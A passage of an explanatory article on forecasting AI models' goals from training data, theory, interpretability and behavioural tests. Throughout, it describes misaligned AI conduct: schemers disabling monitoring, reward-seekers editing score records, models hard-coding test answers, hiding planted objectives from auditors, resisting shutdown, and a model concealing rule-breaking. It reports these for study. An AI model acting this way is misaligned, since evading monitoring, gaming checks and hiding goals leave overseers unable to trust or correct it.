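If α were −0.5 and β were 0.6 (invented values), a model that gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions would give them to about 31% of DIY questions, and one that gives them to 84% of medical questions would give them to about 54% of DIY questions. For a given pair of topics, models of different sizes from different companies mostly fell near the same line. Changing the usual training settings moved a model along the line but rarely off it.

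When the researchers drew the line from four models and used it to predict the fifth, it typically accounted for 94% of the variation in sycophancy but only 67% in unsafe advice. One model barely followed the pattern for one pair of topics. Each pair also has its own line, so researchers need to test other models on a new topic before they can forecast how a model will behave on it.

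## Forecasting wants from a theory of training

A forecaster can use the lines that Mukherjee and colleagues found only with a model that somebody has already fine-tuned. A theory of training might remove that requirement by predicting from the training history which want the model will end up with. Several wants usually fit the same history, so the theory has to include the learner's inductive bias, which determines which one the model learns.

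Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, gives the example of a small network that learned to find cheese in virtual mazes. During training, the cheese was always somewhere near the top-right corner. Three goals would have earned the same reward:

- get the cheese;
- go to the top-right corner, then get the cheese;
- get the cheese if it is near the top-right corner, and otherwise avoid it.

When researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the network went past it and headed for the corner. Hardly anyone would have expected the network to avoid cheese outside the corner, although that goal fits the training just as well. People therefore already know something about inductive bias. Predicting whether the network would seek the cheese or the corner is much harder, and Kokotajlo calls this kind of prediction "more an art than a science (if even that)".

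### How much depends on the starting odds

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Developers train an assistant on human ratings, and it could come to want either to help the user or to win the user's approval. Inductive bias makes "help the user" 20 times as likely at the start, perhaps because pre-training gave the model a clear concept of helping. In most training cases both wants lead to the same answer, so these cases leave the odds alone. In ten cases the raters preferred flattery to help, and each of these favours "win approval" by 1.5 to 1. If training shifts the odds between wants in the way that evidence shifts an observer's odds between theories, the odds on approval become

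(1 ÷ 20) × 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 2.9,

or about 2.9 to 1, which is a probability of 74%. If "help the user" had started out 100 times as likely, the same ten cases would give odds of about 0.58 to 1, or 37%. A forecaster who knew every detail of the data would still not know which want to bet on.

The strength of the ten cases matters too. If each favoured approval by only 1.1 to 1, the probability would be 11% even with the lower starting ratio. A developer can study the ratings to find out how often and how strongly they reward flattery, but nobody has measured the starting ratio well for a large language model.

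Enough cases on one side outweigh the starting odds. Twenty cases at 1.5 to 1 would make approval at least 97% likely from either starting point. With no such cases, the odds would stay where inductive bias put them. This is the situation for options the model never had in training, since no training case shows what it should do with them.

### Which motives training selects

The behavioral selection model, which the non-profit Redwood Research published in December 2025, is a theory of how training shifts these odds. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, explains how it works. The theory is about "cognitive patterns", parts of a model's thinking that affect what it does.

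Suppose one such pattern leads a model to fake a test result. The faked result earns a high score, so the training program strengthens whatever produced it, including the pattern. The pattern's actions have therefore made it more likely to survive into the released model. The theory represents these steps as a causal graph that runs from the pattern's actions, through the score, to the pattern's influence after release. A forecaster then asks which patterns would do most to bring about their own influence and expects to find those in the finished model.

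The post describes three kinds of pattern that would do well. A *fitness-seeker* wants reward, or influence after release, for its own sake. A *schemer* can have almost any other long-term goal, and tries to get through training because release will give it more power to pursue that goal. A *kludge* is a collection of narrower wants, such as passing tests and saying agreeable things, that together produce high-scoring behaviour.

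A fitness-seeker, a schemer and a kludge would all fake the test, but they might act differently if given a new option, such as access to the record of their own scores. A fitness-seeker that wants reward would probably edit the record. A schemer might disable the monitoring software instead. A kludge might do neither, because nothing in training taught it to like editing records. The post similarly argues that a capable reward-seeker would find creative new ways to get reward, while a kludge is unlikely to pursue an unprecedented strategy competently.

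The theory can't rank the three patterns by selection alone. If they produce identical behaviour throughout training, selection favours them equally, and which one the model ends up with depends on inductive bias. Selection does work against patterns that score worse, such as strict honesty when raters prefer flattery. This gives developers a useful but coarse forecast.

The follow-up describes the theory as quite predictive in the short to medium term, but expresses regret for not having stressed what it leaves out. One omission is that a model may reflect on its motives and change them, which "might be the dominant cause of AI motivations". The theory also leaves out culture, which gives people many wants that don't come from selection on their ancestors' behaviour. AIs that remember more and communicate with one another might similarly develop new wants after release, when the developer's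 training signal no longer applies.

### Selecting a character

Anthropic's *The persona selection model* starts instead from the observation that AI assistants can seem surprisingly human. Claude once told Anthropic employees that it would deliver snacks to them in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. It is hard to see how that claim would have earned a reward, but a human character might say it. Kokotajlo describes a theory of this kind, in which pre-training teaches a model to play many characters and post-training fixes one in place. If future AIs draw their characters from stories about AI, their goals might come from science fiction.

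A forecaster using the behavioral selection model studies what earns reward, while one using a persona theory asks what sort of character would have written the training answers. The insecure-code experiment supports the persona approach, because the misalignment didn't appear when users had asked for insecure code for educational purposes. A person who secretly sabotages a customer's software probably has other bad traits, while a teacher who writes flawed examples needn't have any.

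But researchers had found that result before they used personas to explain it. Broad misalignment can also follow from reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in a task to earn reward. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported this in 2025, using the kind of training Anthropic uses for its production models. Either theory can explain their result. The model may have become the sort of character who cheats, or it may have learned to seek reward by any means it could find. A forecaster would need to know which is right, because they imply different behavior when the model has a new way to get reward.

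### The AI 2027 forecast

Kokotajlo's forecast is part of *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which an AI company automates its own research. It is about Agent-3, a fictional system that can do a research engineer's work ten times faster than a human. Kokotajlo and two of his co-authors, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, each estimated how likely various kinds of goal were to be prominent in Agent-3's behaviour. Several kinds can be prominent at once, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

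| Kind of goal | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's written specification | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What the developers intend | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| An unintended version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Proxies, or broadly useful goals such as gaining resources | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Anything else | 50% | 90% | 50% |

The three men worked on the same scenario, yet Kokotajlo's probability that reward will be a prominent goal is ten times Larsen's. Larsen is most confident in the catch-all category, which would be of very little use to a developer deciding what to prepare for.

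Some of these rows resemble the motives in the behavioral selection model. Fitness-seekers fit the row for reward, and kludges are similar to proxies. Schemers have no row because their long-term goal could be nearly anything. Kokotajlo does mention that almost any goal might lead a model to perform well in training, in which case the model might end up with the simplest or most natural one.

His discussion of reward shows why the estimates differ so much. The argument for expecting a model to become obsessed with reward is that a model with any other goal will sometimes score lower, and training will correct it each time. But conflicts between reward and the model's other goals may be rare, training has a finite number of steps, and most people aren't obsessed with their own brain's reward system. In the odds example, the authors disagree about where the odds begin, how many cases favour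 reward, and how strongly those cases favour it.

The authors also thought it likely that Agent-3's goals would depend on its circumstances, putting the probability at 80%, 90% and 80%. For example, it might do whatever earns reward in 95% of situations and obey the specification in the 5% where the wording is completely clear. Kokotajlo compares this to someone who thinks only about their career until they see a child drowning, a change that a forecaster would have missed even after watching them at the office for years.

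In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland recalled that the authors had given one outcome a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. He explained that an AI's exact goal is so hard to predict that any single answer will be unlikely. Agent-3 is fictional, so nobody can check the estimates against it, but forecasters could use some of the same categories for real systems.

### Why behaviour doesn't reveal the odds

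Researchers can train many models and count how often each behaviour appears, as McCoy and colleagues did with a hundred copies of BERT. To measure inductive bias by counting wants instead, they would have to infer each model's wants from its behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that inferring an agent's preferences takes more than observation. They describe an agent by a reward function R, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour π, so that p(R) = π. The planner includes all the agent's skills, mistakes and biases. An observer sees only π and has to work out both p and R.

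Consider an animal that always chooses honey over bananas and bananas over strawberries. It may want sweetness and be good at getting it. It may hate sweetness and be so bad at planning that it always picks what it likes least. Or it may want nothing and simply have a fixed habit. In general, if −p is the planner that treats every reward function as if its signs were reversed, then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π,

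so an agent with exactly the opposite wants can behave in exactly the same way. Adding sucralose to the menu doesn't help, because whichever food the animal chooses, all three explanations can accommodate the choice. The observer in this argument already knows what the animal would do in every possible situation.

Preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out the animal that hates sweetness, even though most people would dismiss that idea as needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Reversing the signs adds hardly anything to the program, so the opposite wants are about as simple as the real ones. The explanation with no wants is among the simplest, since it needs only a description of the behaviour. A sensible account of a person's wants and mistakes is probably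 longer, because it must include details such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what the person will pay for chocolate. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last claim but don't prove it, and the whole result assumes a reasonable choice of programming language.

If forecasters knew what a system would do in every situation, they wouldn't need to know what it wants. In practice they see only some of its behaviour, and they also want to know what will happen when the system becomes more capable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, had a habit of boxing in Minecraft players. A more skilful version would build better boxes if the model had an odd idea of protection, but would stop if the model had just been bad at the game.

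The solution is to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about the planner or the reward function that observation can't supply. For example, one can assume that people usually choose what they want and make random mistakes. This assumption can fail badly, because human mistakes are often systematic. Still, people often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, so they must share some such assumptions. For an AI, one might assume that a model that plans well in mathematics isn't planning as badly as possible elsewhere. That would rule out the sign-reversed wants, but it wouldn't distinguish a fitness-seeker from a schemer, since both plan well.

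The result also applies only when behaviour is the only evidence available. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* recommends adding evidence from the model's internals and from interventions that distinguish between competing motives.

### Measuring simplicity in a network

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, offers a way to measure how strongly a network is biased toward one solution over another without first deciding what a network with either solution would want. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) use the theory to influence which of two solutions a network learns.

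The main quantity is the local learning coefficient, λ. Around a solution, there is a volume of parameter settings whose loss is within some small amount ε of the solution's own. Halving ε shrinks that volume by a factor of about 2^λ. For instance, if the loss is (w − 3)², it stays below ε as long as w is within √ε of 3, so halving ε divides the range by √2 and λ is 1/2. If the loss is (w − 3)⁴, it is flatter near 3, so the range shrinks less and λ is 1/4. A solution with a lower λ leaves its parameters more room to vary and counts as simpler in the theory.

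For an ideal learner that updates its odds on n examples, the logarithm of the odds on solution A against solution B is roughly

n(L_B − L_A) + (λ_B − λ_A) ln n,

where L is the average loss of each solution. If both fit the data equally well, the term with the losses disappears and the learner prefers the solution with the lower λ. A difference of 2 in λ would give odds of about a million to one after 1,000 examples, leaving out some smaller terms.

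The data can still override this preference. Suppose A is simpler by the same amount, but its loss is worse by 0.01 per example. After 1,000 examples, A would still be about 45 times as likely as B. After 10,000, B would be overwhelmingly more likely, because the loss term grows in proportion to n, while the simplicity term grows only with the logarithm of n.

Wang and Murfet tested the theory on small networks that classify strings of brackets. A network could check that the brackets nest properly, or check only that there are equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Both methods classified every training example correctly, but they give different answers for a string such as ")(". The researchers calculated how each training example affected the λ of each method. The most influential strings were almost properly nested or had almost equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. When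 the researchers changed the weight of such examples and retrained the networks, the share that learned each method shifted as they expected from the theory.

This comes closer than the other theories to supplying the missing odds, but it describes an ideal learner, and the claim that gradient descent favors the same solutions is still a hypothesis. Calculating λ for a solution also requires a network that has already learned it, so a developer worried about a want that no model has yet acquired can't do this. Wanting approval is also very different from counting brackets.

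The results of Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that inductive bias also depends on where in a network the learning happens. Unsafe advice generally spread less to new topics when they fine-tuned only the last three layers of a model than when they fine-tuned only the first three. The line relating the trained topic to the new one was shallower in 48 of 50 comparisons. Weight decay and low-rank updates, two common ways of restraining what a model learns, had much less effect on the line. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made little difference. A good theory would have to explain why this choice matters more for unsafe advice than for sycophancy.

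Practical experience doesn't fill the gap yet. According to *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026), even experts often can't anticipate how the training data or their order will affect the course of a network's learning.

### Predicting behaviour straight from the data

A forecaster can also try to predict a model's behaviour from its training data without first working out what it wants. Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to what a model does, but researchers mostly use it after training, to trace a behaviour back to its source.

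Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to simulate the effect of training a model without actually training it. They ran the new data through a model that had not been trained on it and averaged the model's internal activity across all the examples. They then added a multiple of this average to the model's activity while it answered questions about its favourite animal, leader or place. The data contained no obvious reference to the preferences it was meant to instil, and neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o detected any. The table shows how often the model Qwen3-14B named each favourite.

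| Favourite | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The predictions for pandas and the UK are close. The one for Reagan has the right direction but badly underestimates the change, and the one for New York has the wrong direction. Even the close predictions are less impressive than they look, because the researchers tried several multiples of the average and reported the best result. A real forecaster wouldn't know in advance which multiple to choose.

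Chen and colleagues tested their purpose-built forecaster more strictly, on models and datasets that were new to it. On a version of the test in which half the cases went wrong, it was right 69.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Whichever fault it was asked about, it relied almost entirely on one rating of how strongly the data push a model towards its most likely kind of misbehaviour. This is roughly what one would expect if bad training data bring out a generally bad character. When a model was asked to forecast the effects of its own training, its forecasts were slightly worse than chance.

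Data that look harmless are harder to judge. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on business-skills data that was found, after the model's release, to have made it more dishonest. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) mentions this case and reports a test of whether experts can foresee such effects. Machine-learning researchers were shown samples from 64 datasets and asked which of eight behaviours each dataset would cause, such as resisting shutdown or writing as if in the nineteenth century. One dataset in the paper's wider collection consists of answers to everyday questions, yet a model trained on it responded to criticism with repetitive apologies.

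In 63% of trials, the 21 researchers whose answers counted named a behaviour that the dataset actually caused. Random guessing would have scored 50%, because most datasets caused several of the eight behaviours. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86%, but it often answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets caused. A forecaster who always gave that answer would have done slightly better than the researchers. When only the behaviour that each dataset was meant to cause counted as correct, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57% and the researchers 21%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that an AI can find signals in training data that experts miss.

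The collection deliberately includes many datasets with surprising effects, so these scores probably understate how well people would do on ordinary data. Of the datasets that Ye and colleagues collected, 72% also caused the intended behaviour in all five other models they tried. The figure was 84% for datasets whose effect the AI forecasters all predicted correctly and 53% for those they all got wrong. Some effects disappeared when the researchers repeated the training on the same model, so even a perfect reader of the data couldn't have predicted every result.

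The researchers also tried the harder task of forecasting without a list. Claude Opus 4.8 read samples from each dataset and named four side effects it thought training might have. For 19% of the datasets, none of its four guesses matched the intended behaviour at all.

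## Forecasting wants by looking inside the model

Ye and colleagues' forecasters had only training data. Once training ends, a developer can also study the model's internal computations, which is called *interpretability*. A chemist who knew the structure of the sweet receptor was in a similar position, able to see the mechanism well but without a list of what would activate it. Researchers have become fairly good at finding the parts of a network that produce a known behaviour, but they have much less evidence about whether those parts reveal what a model would pursue with options it has never had.

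### Directions and features

As a language model processes a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token. The parameters stay fixed after training, but the activations change with the input. A tendency to flatter should therefore leave some trace in the activations when the model flatters someone.

The simplest way to find the trace is to look for a direction. A researcher writes pairs of prompts, one that gets the model to flatter and one that gets it to answer plainly, then averages the activations for each group and subtracts the plain average from the flattering one. Suppose a layer had only three numbers, and the averages were (4, 1, 2) for flattery and (1, 1, −2) for plain answers. The difference, (3, 0, 4), is the direction, and its length is 5. To score a new activation, we multiply each of its numbers by the matching number in the direction,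 add up the results and divide by 5. The plain average scores −1 and the flattering average scores 4. An activation of (2, 7, 1) scores 2, so it lies three fifths of the way from plain to flattering. Real layers have thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

This method finds only traits that somebody thought to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* starts without a list of traits. It is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary:

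activation ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Researchers call the directions d *features*, and for any one token nearly all of the strengths f are zero. They name a feature after reading the texts that activate it most strongly, but the name can be misleading. *The Story So Far*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a feature that researchers thought meant "God" but that might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no logical connection to God. The post adds that different teams' maps of the same model disagreed.

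A feature might be active whenever a model flatters, yet not cause the flattery. To test whether it does, researchers add a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations while the model runs and see whether the model flatters more, then subtract it and see whether the model flatters less. They call this *steering*.

### The cheese and the corner

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) is an early attempt to look inside a trained agent for its goals. It studies the maze network from Kokotajlo's example, which has 3.5 million parameters and was trained by Langosco and colleagues. The network receives the maze as a small picture and moves one square at a time. During training, it found cheese in a corner area of 5 × 5 squares.

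Before the results came out, Alexander Turner, who led the project and co-wrote the paper, asked readers to forecast them in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, posted under his online name, TurnTrout. He promised to publish the findings whether or not they were impressive. Several readers expected the network to head for the top right but turn aside for cheese that was close enough.

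That was about right, though the network ignored the cheese less often than Kokotajlo's short description might suggest. In roughly 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Without looking inside the network, Mini and colleagues could predict its choice with 82.4% accuracy from three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the distance from the decision point to the cheese, measured both in a straight line and in steps. Straight-line distance mattered even after they allowed for the number of steps, which suggests that the network responds to cheese that looks near.

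Readers disagreed more about what the researchers would find inside the network. Four readers gave probabilities for what kind of goal it had.

| Reader | One overall goal | Several goals, depending on the situation | Something stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | No number | 99% |
| B | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| C | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| D | 80% | 15% | 5% |

Mini and colleagues concluded that the network had several goals that depended on the situation. Only reader B had given that answer a probability above 50%. But the categories were loosely defined, and reader A declined to give a probability for that answer because it depended on the definition. The team also judged its own result, and it had started from a theory that predicts several goals.

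About halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that works roughly like a map of the maze. The researchers found 11 channels with high values where the cheese was. To check whether the network used them, they replaced the values in these channels with those from another maze. The network's preferred move at the decision point changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was somewhere else, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mostly, but not entirely, through the location of the cheese.

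The researchers then set one of 32,768 activations to a large positive value. The network often went to the matching place in the maze and ignored the real cheese. Five readers had estimated a 1% to 40% chance that changing at most 0.01% of the activations could send the network to a range of destinations in three quarters of mazes. This edit changed only 0.003%, but it worked poorly for places far from the network's usual route to the corner, so it isn't clear that it met that standard. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, which means the network had other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers hadn't found.

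Some edits worked only one way. The researchers calculated a "cheese" direction by taking the network's activations for a maze with cheese and subtracting those for the same maze without it. Subtracting this direction often made the network behave as if the cheese weren't there, but adding it didn't make the network seek cheese more. Adding a similar direction for the corner drew the network towards the corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the network away. Some of these results surprised the researchers, even though they had built the directions themselves.

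The eleven channels also show where the cheese is, but not whether the network will go there. Sometimes it did not go to the cheese, and sometimes it did not go to the edited location either. Every maze offered the same few moves, so none tested a new option, such as a button that delivers the reward without any cheese. Nobody could tell from the cheese location shown in the channels whether the network would press that button.

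### Predicting a rule from familiar inputs

A stricter test is to examine a network only on familiar inputs, forecast its behaviour on unfamiliar ones, and then check the forecast. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to 270 small networks trained on a bracket puzzle like Wang and Murfet's. A network can solve the puzzle by checking the nesting or by counting, and all 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings.

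The researchers looked at attention heads, the parts of a network that control how much weight it gives to each token. In some networks, certain heads gave systematically different weights to brackets that broke the nesting rule and brackets that didn't. If a network had heads that did this on familiar strings, it usually followed the nesting rule on strings where the two rules disagree. The heads helped predict which rule a network would follow even when the researchers already knew its size and training settings. In a second experiment, with 79 networks that turned English statements into questions, a similar pattern predicted which grammatical rule a network would follow.

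When the researchers disabled these heads, they found that some had been working against the nesting rule. The heads were a reliable sign of the rule without being its cause, much as red hair is a sign of unusual tolerance to painkillers, an example Li and colleagues take from genetics. So a forecaster can make good predictions from a network's internals with the wrong explanation of how the network works, or no explanation at all.

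It is hard to know which internal signs to trust. Li and colleagues could check theirs by observing how hundreds of networks behaved on the unfamiliar strings. A developer usually has one finished frontier model and a few related models, and can't safely let any of them take control of their own ratings to learn which internal signs accompany that behaviour.

Some networks in the experiment also judged unfamiliar strings by the first bracket alone. They can't have been using this rule on familiar strings, because it gets half of the negative training examples wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early in training, and that the networks learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. An examiner who knew only about nesting and counting would have had no reason to look for it. The túngara frog's bias towards its ancestors' calls may be a similar leftover.

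### The toxic persona

Language models have much richer internals than bracket classifiers. The best-known attempt to find a character trait in them is *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), which set out to explain why GPT-4o unexpectedly became broadly malicious after training on insecure code or bad advice. This is the OpenAI research behind the claim that such training strengthens a "misaligned persona".

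Researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations to extract 2.1 million features. They ran the model on 44 questions meant to reveal misalignment, before and after the harmful training, and picked 1,000 features that had become more active. They then steered the original model with each of these features and kept the ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers. To interpret those ten, they read the texts that activated them.

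The strongest feature responded to speech by morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks that use role-play. The researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the ordinary GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions made them behave better. Several of the other features were related to sarcasm. These results support OpenAI's explanation.

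Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering with single features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time and returned misaligned models almost to normal. The researchers also searched a million web documents for the features' origins and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

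So the explanation is well supported, but it came after the fact, because the method needed a model that had already gone wrong and a set of questions that showed how. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that their case was easy because the harmful training was short and its effects were obvious. The toxic persona feature also separated the misaligned models from the others perfectly, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers had first selected the feature for its rise in nine of those misaligned models.

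Some of their results come close to forecasts. When only 5% of the training examples were harmful, the toxic persona feature was already noticeably more active, but the ordinary test found no misaligned answers until the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. A developer watching the feature would have had an earlier warning. In another case, a model trained to cheat on coding tasks scored 0% on the misalignment test. Yet the feature, which the researchers had chosen for a different kind of misbehaviour, was more active in that model, and other tests found that the model had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

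Wang and colleagues also ranked features by how much their activation rose on the training data alone, without the revealing questions. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were among the top 100. Someone reading the list might well have become suspicious, but would have had to decide which of the 100 features mattered.

*Persona Vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen and other researchers, uses directions for character traits to screen data before training for the changes it would cause. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) applies a related idea to ability. It estimates which features fine-tuning will change, and uses them to predict how the model's scores will shift in different subjects. For one model, the correlation between predicted and actual shifts was between 0.65 and 0.78, depending on how the researchers built the autoencoder. In a separate comparison on another model, predicting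 directly from the activations didn't work, so identifying what training will change seems essential. But test scores in familiar subjects are easier to check than wants, and the method doesn't predict what a model would do with a new option.

### Hunting for planted objectives

Unlike Wang and colleagues, an auditor of a new model often doesn't know what to look for. Researchers have imitated this situation by planting a secret in a model and asking others to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of four teams discovered the objective. This shows that an audit can succeed, but four teams and one model are too few to tell which methods were responsible.

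*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) was a much larger comparison, with 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess to it. One model subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another tried to make users emotionally attached to it. The auditor was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with each model and use one extra tool. It could make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour at the end, and succeeded if any was right.

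| What the auditor had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, written by a helper AI | 58.0% |
| Simulated messages from users, with a helper AI | 53.2% |
| Openings that the model had to continue as its own answer, with a helper AI | 51.6% |
| Results of a standard set of automated tests | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

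The three best tools use only what the model writes. Tools that read or change activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for the easiest group of models, but made the auditor slightly worse on models trained more strongly against confessing. Steering models towards honesty did harm because they often confessed to faults they didn't have.

Looking at the internals sometimes helped the auditor. One model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever it discussed specific laws. The auditor found this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which revealed features for regulation and criticism of government. Another model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. The autoencoder revealed a highly relevant feature, for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the auditor kept asking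 general questions about coding. It could read the feature but couldn't infer the behaviour from it. A better auditor might have done so, and Haiku is a small model.

Planted objectives may also be unusually easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models with narrow extra training and found traces of that training in their activations even on unrelated text, strong enough to mask the traces of ordinary chat training. The paper concludes that these traces are artificially strong, because normal post-training mixes many kinds of data and aims, which should leave weaker, more scattered signs. The way a behaviour is planted also greatly affects how easy it is to find. Averaged across tools, Sheshadri and colleagues' auditor succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing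 it, and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned it from example conversations. A want that develops over months of training, without anyone planting it, could be even harder to find.

### Audits before release

Developers now use these methods on their own frontier models. Anthropic tried several in its February 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, including sparse autoencoders, attribution graphs and activation oracles. Attribution graphs trace how features influence one another as the model produces an output. Activation oracles are models trained to describe another model's activations in words.

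The company's April assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic decided not to make generally available because of its capabilities, is more revealing. According to *Section 4a*, part of an independent online summary of the model's system card, Anthropic also kept the model out of its own agentic tools until staff had completed a 24-hour round of alignment tests. When the model broke rules, its internals regularly contained representations of rule-breaking, concealment and manipulation, even when its written reasoning showed no sign of them. The assessment found no coherent misaligned goals.

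*White-Box Interpretability*, another page of that summary, describes an episode in which the model was working around a problem with some files. It proposed emptying them instead of deleting them, and a feature that the researchers had labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. An automated search of training transcripts for unusually strong features found episodes like this one. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 also sometimes acted recklessly on a user's behalf, and that its internals indicated it was "aware that these actions are transgressive".

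Nobody could have got this information from the written reasoning alone, and it makes honest confusion a less likely explanation for the rule-breaking. However, it describes an action that the model was already taking. To forecast from it, one would need to know when these representations lead to the action. The same summary reports that features for transgression promote an action when moderately active but trigger a refusal when very active. A developer might therefore correctly predict that a new option would activate such a feature but be wrong about whether the model would take that option.

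Features for positive emotions made the model deliberate less and act more destructively, while those for negative emotions had the opposite effect. A forecaster relying on the features' names would probably have expected the reverse.

How reassuring is it that the audit of Mythos Preview found no coherent misaligned goals? That depends on how likely the audit was to find one. Suppose that, before the audit, there was a 10% chance that the model had a hidden goal, and that the audit never raises a false alarm. If it would detect a real goal 58% of the time, as the best tool did in AuditBench, a clean result lowers the chance to

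(0.1 × 0.42) ÷ (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) ≈ 4.5%.

With the 22.2% success rate for the hardest models, the chance only falls to about 8%. Anthropic's staff may do much better than a small AI agent with one extra tool, but nobody has measured the detection rate for natural goals in frontier models.

### From a representation to a choice

Suppose an auditor finds a clear feature for "the user approves of this answer" in an assistant, and confirms by steering that it affects what the assistant writes. An assistant that wants approval would have such a feature, but one that wants to help might have it too, because approval is usually a good sign that help has succeeded. In both assistants, the feature becomes more active when a user says thank you, and lowering it might prompt another attempt at the answer. The two might still act differently if they could edit the record of their ratings.

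The auditor could describe this option to each assistant and record its activations. This would provide some evidence, but an assistant may treat the description as a story or a test question, so its activations might not match those a real option would produce. A more ambitious approach is to work out the whole computation that leads from the approval feature to an action, then calculate its result for a new option. Researchers found eleven relevant channels in the maze network, whose inputs were small pictures of mazes, but knew they had missed others, and nobody has come close to a complete account of a frontier model.

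The tools may work worse in unfamiliar situations. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes feeding GPT-2, a small model from 2019, text with more and more typing errors. As the text became less like the training data, the sparse autoencoder reconstructed the activations less accurately and detected more concepts that weren't there. The growing error can warn that the input is unfamiliar, but it also means that the feature names are least trustworthy in the cases a forecaster most needs to understand. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), which argues that interpretability could help to predict off-distribution behaviour, still calls detecting such failures "a significant challenge".

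A model's wants can also change after an audit. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code, the misaligned answers almost disappeared. This could help people repair models, but it also means a small amount of further training can make an audit out of date. A system that keeps learning after release would need new audits, and each could find only wants that had already formed.

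Some wants may not exist in any readable form until the option to satisfy them exists. An anatomist with a perfect map of an ancestral human's brain might have found the circuits that reward sweetness and fat, and could have made a good rough forecast from them, but the brain would have had no circuit for ice cream.

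## Forecasting wants by testing behaviour

Developers can give a finished model options that its training never included, in a setting where little depends on the choice, and predict that it will choose the same way when the options are real. Similarly, someone could have found out whether ancestral humans liked ice cream by offering them some, even though their brains had no circuit for it. The prediction fails if the model treats a described option differently from a real one, or if it behaves differently because it has recognised a test.

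### Asking a model to choose

The easiest way to offer a model an option is to describe it. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, showed 23 language models pairs of outcomes and asked which they would prefer, accepting only "A" or "B" as an answer. The 500 outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property.

The researchers then looked for a utility function, a set of scores that would account for the choices. Each outcome x gets an average score μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for some inconsistency. The predicted share of times that the model picks x over y is

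Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations on a bell curve into a share. Suppose three outcomes have average scores of 2, 1 and 0, each with a variance of 0.5. The model should pick the first over the second 84% of the time, and the second over the third 84% of the time. It should pick the first over the third 98% of the time, and a researcher could forecast this without ever having asked.

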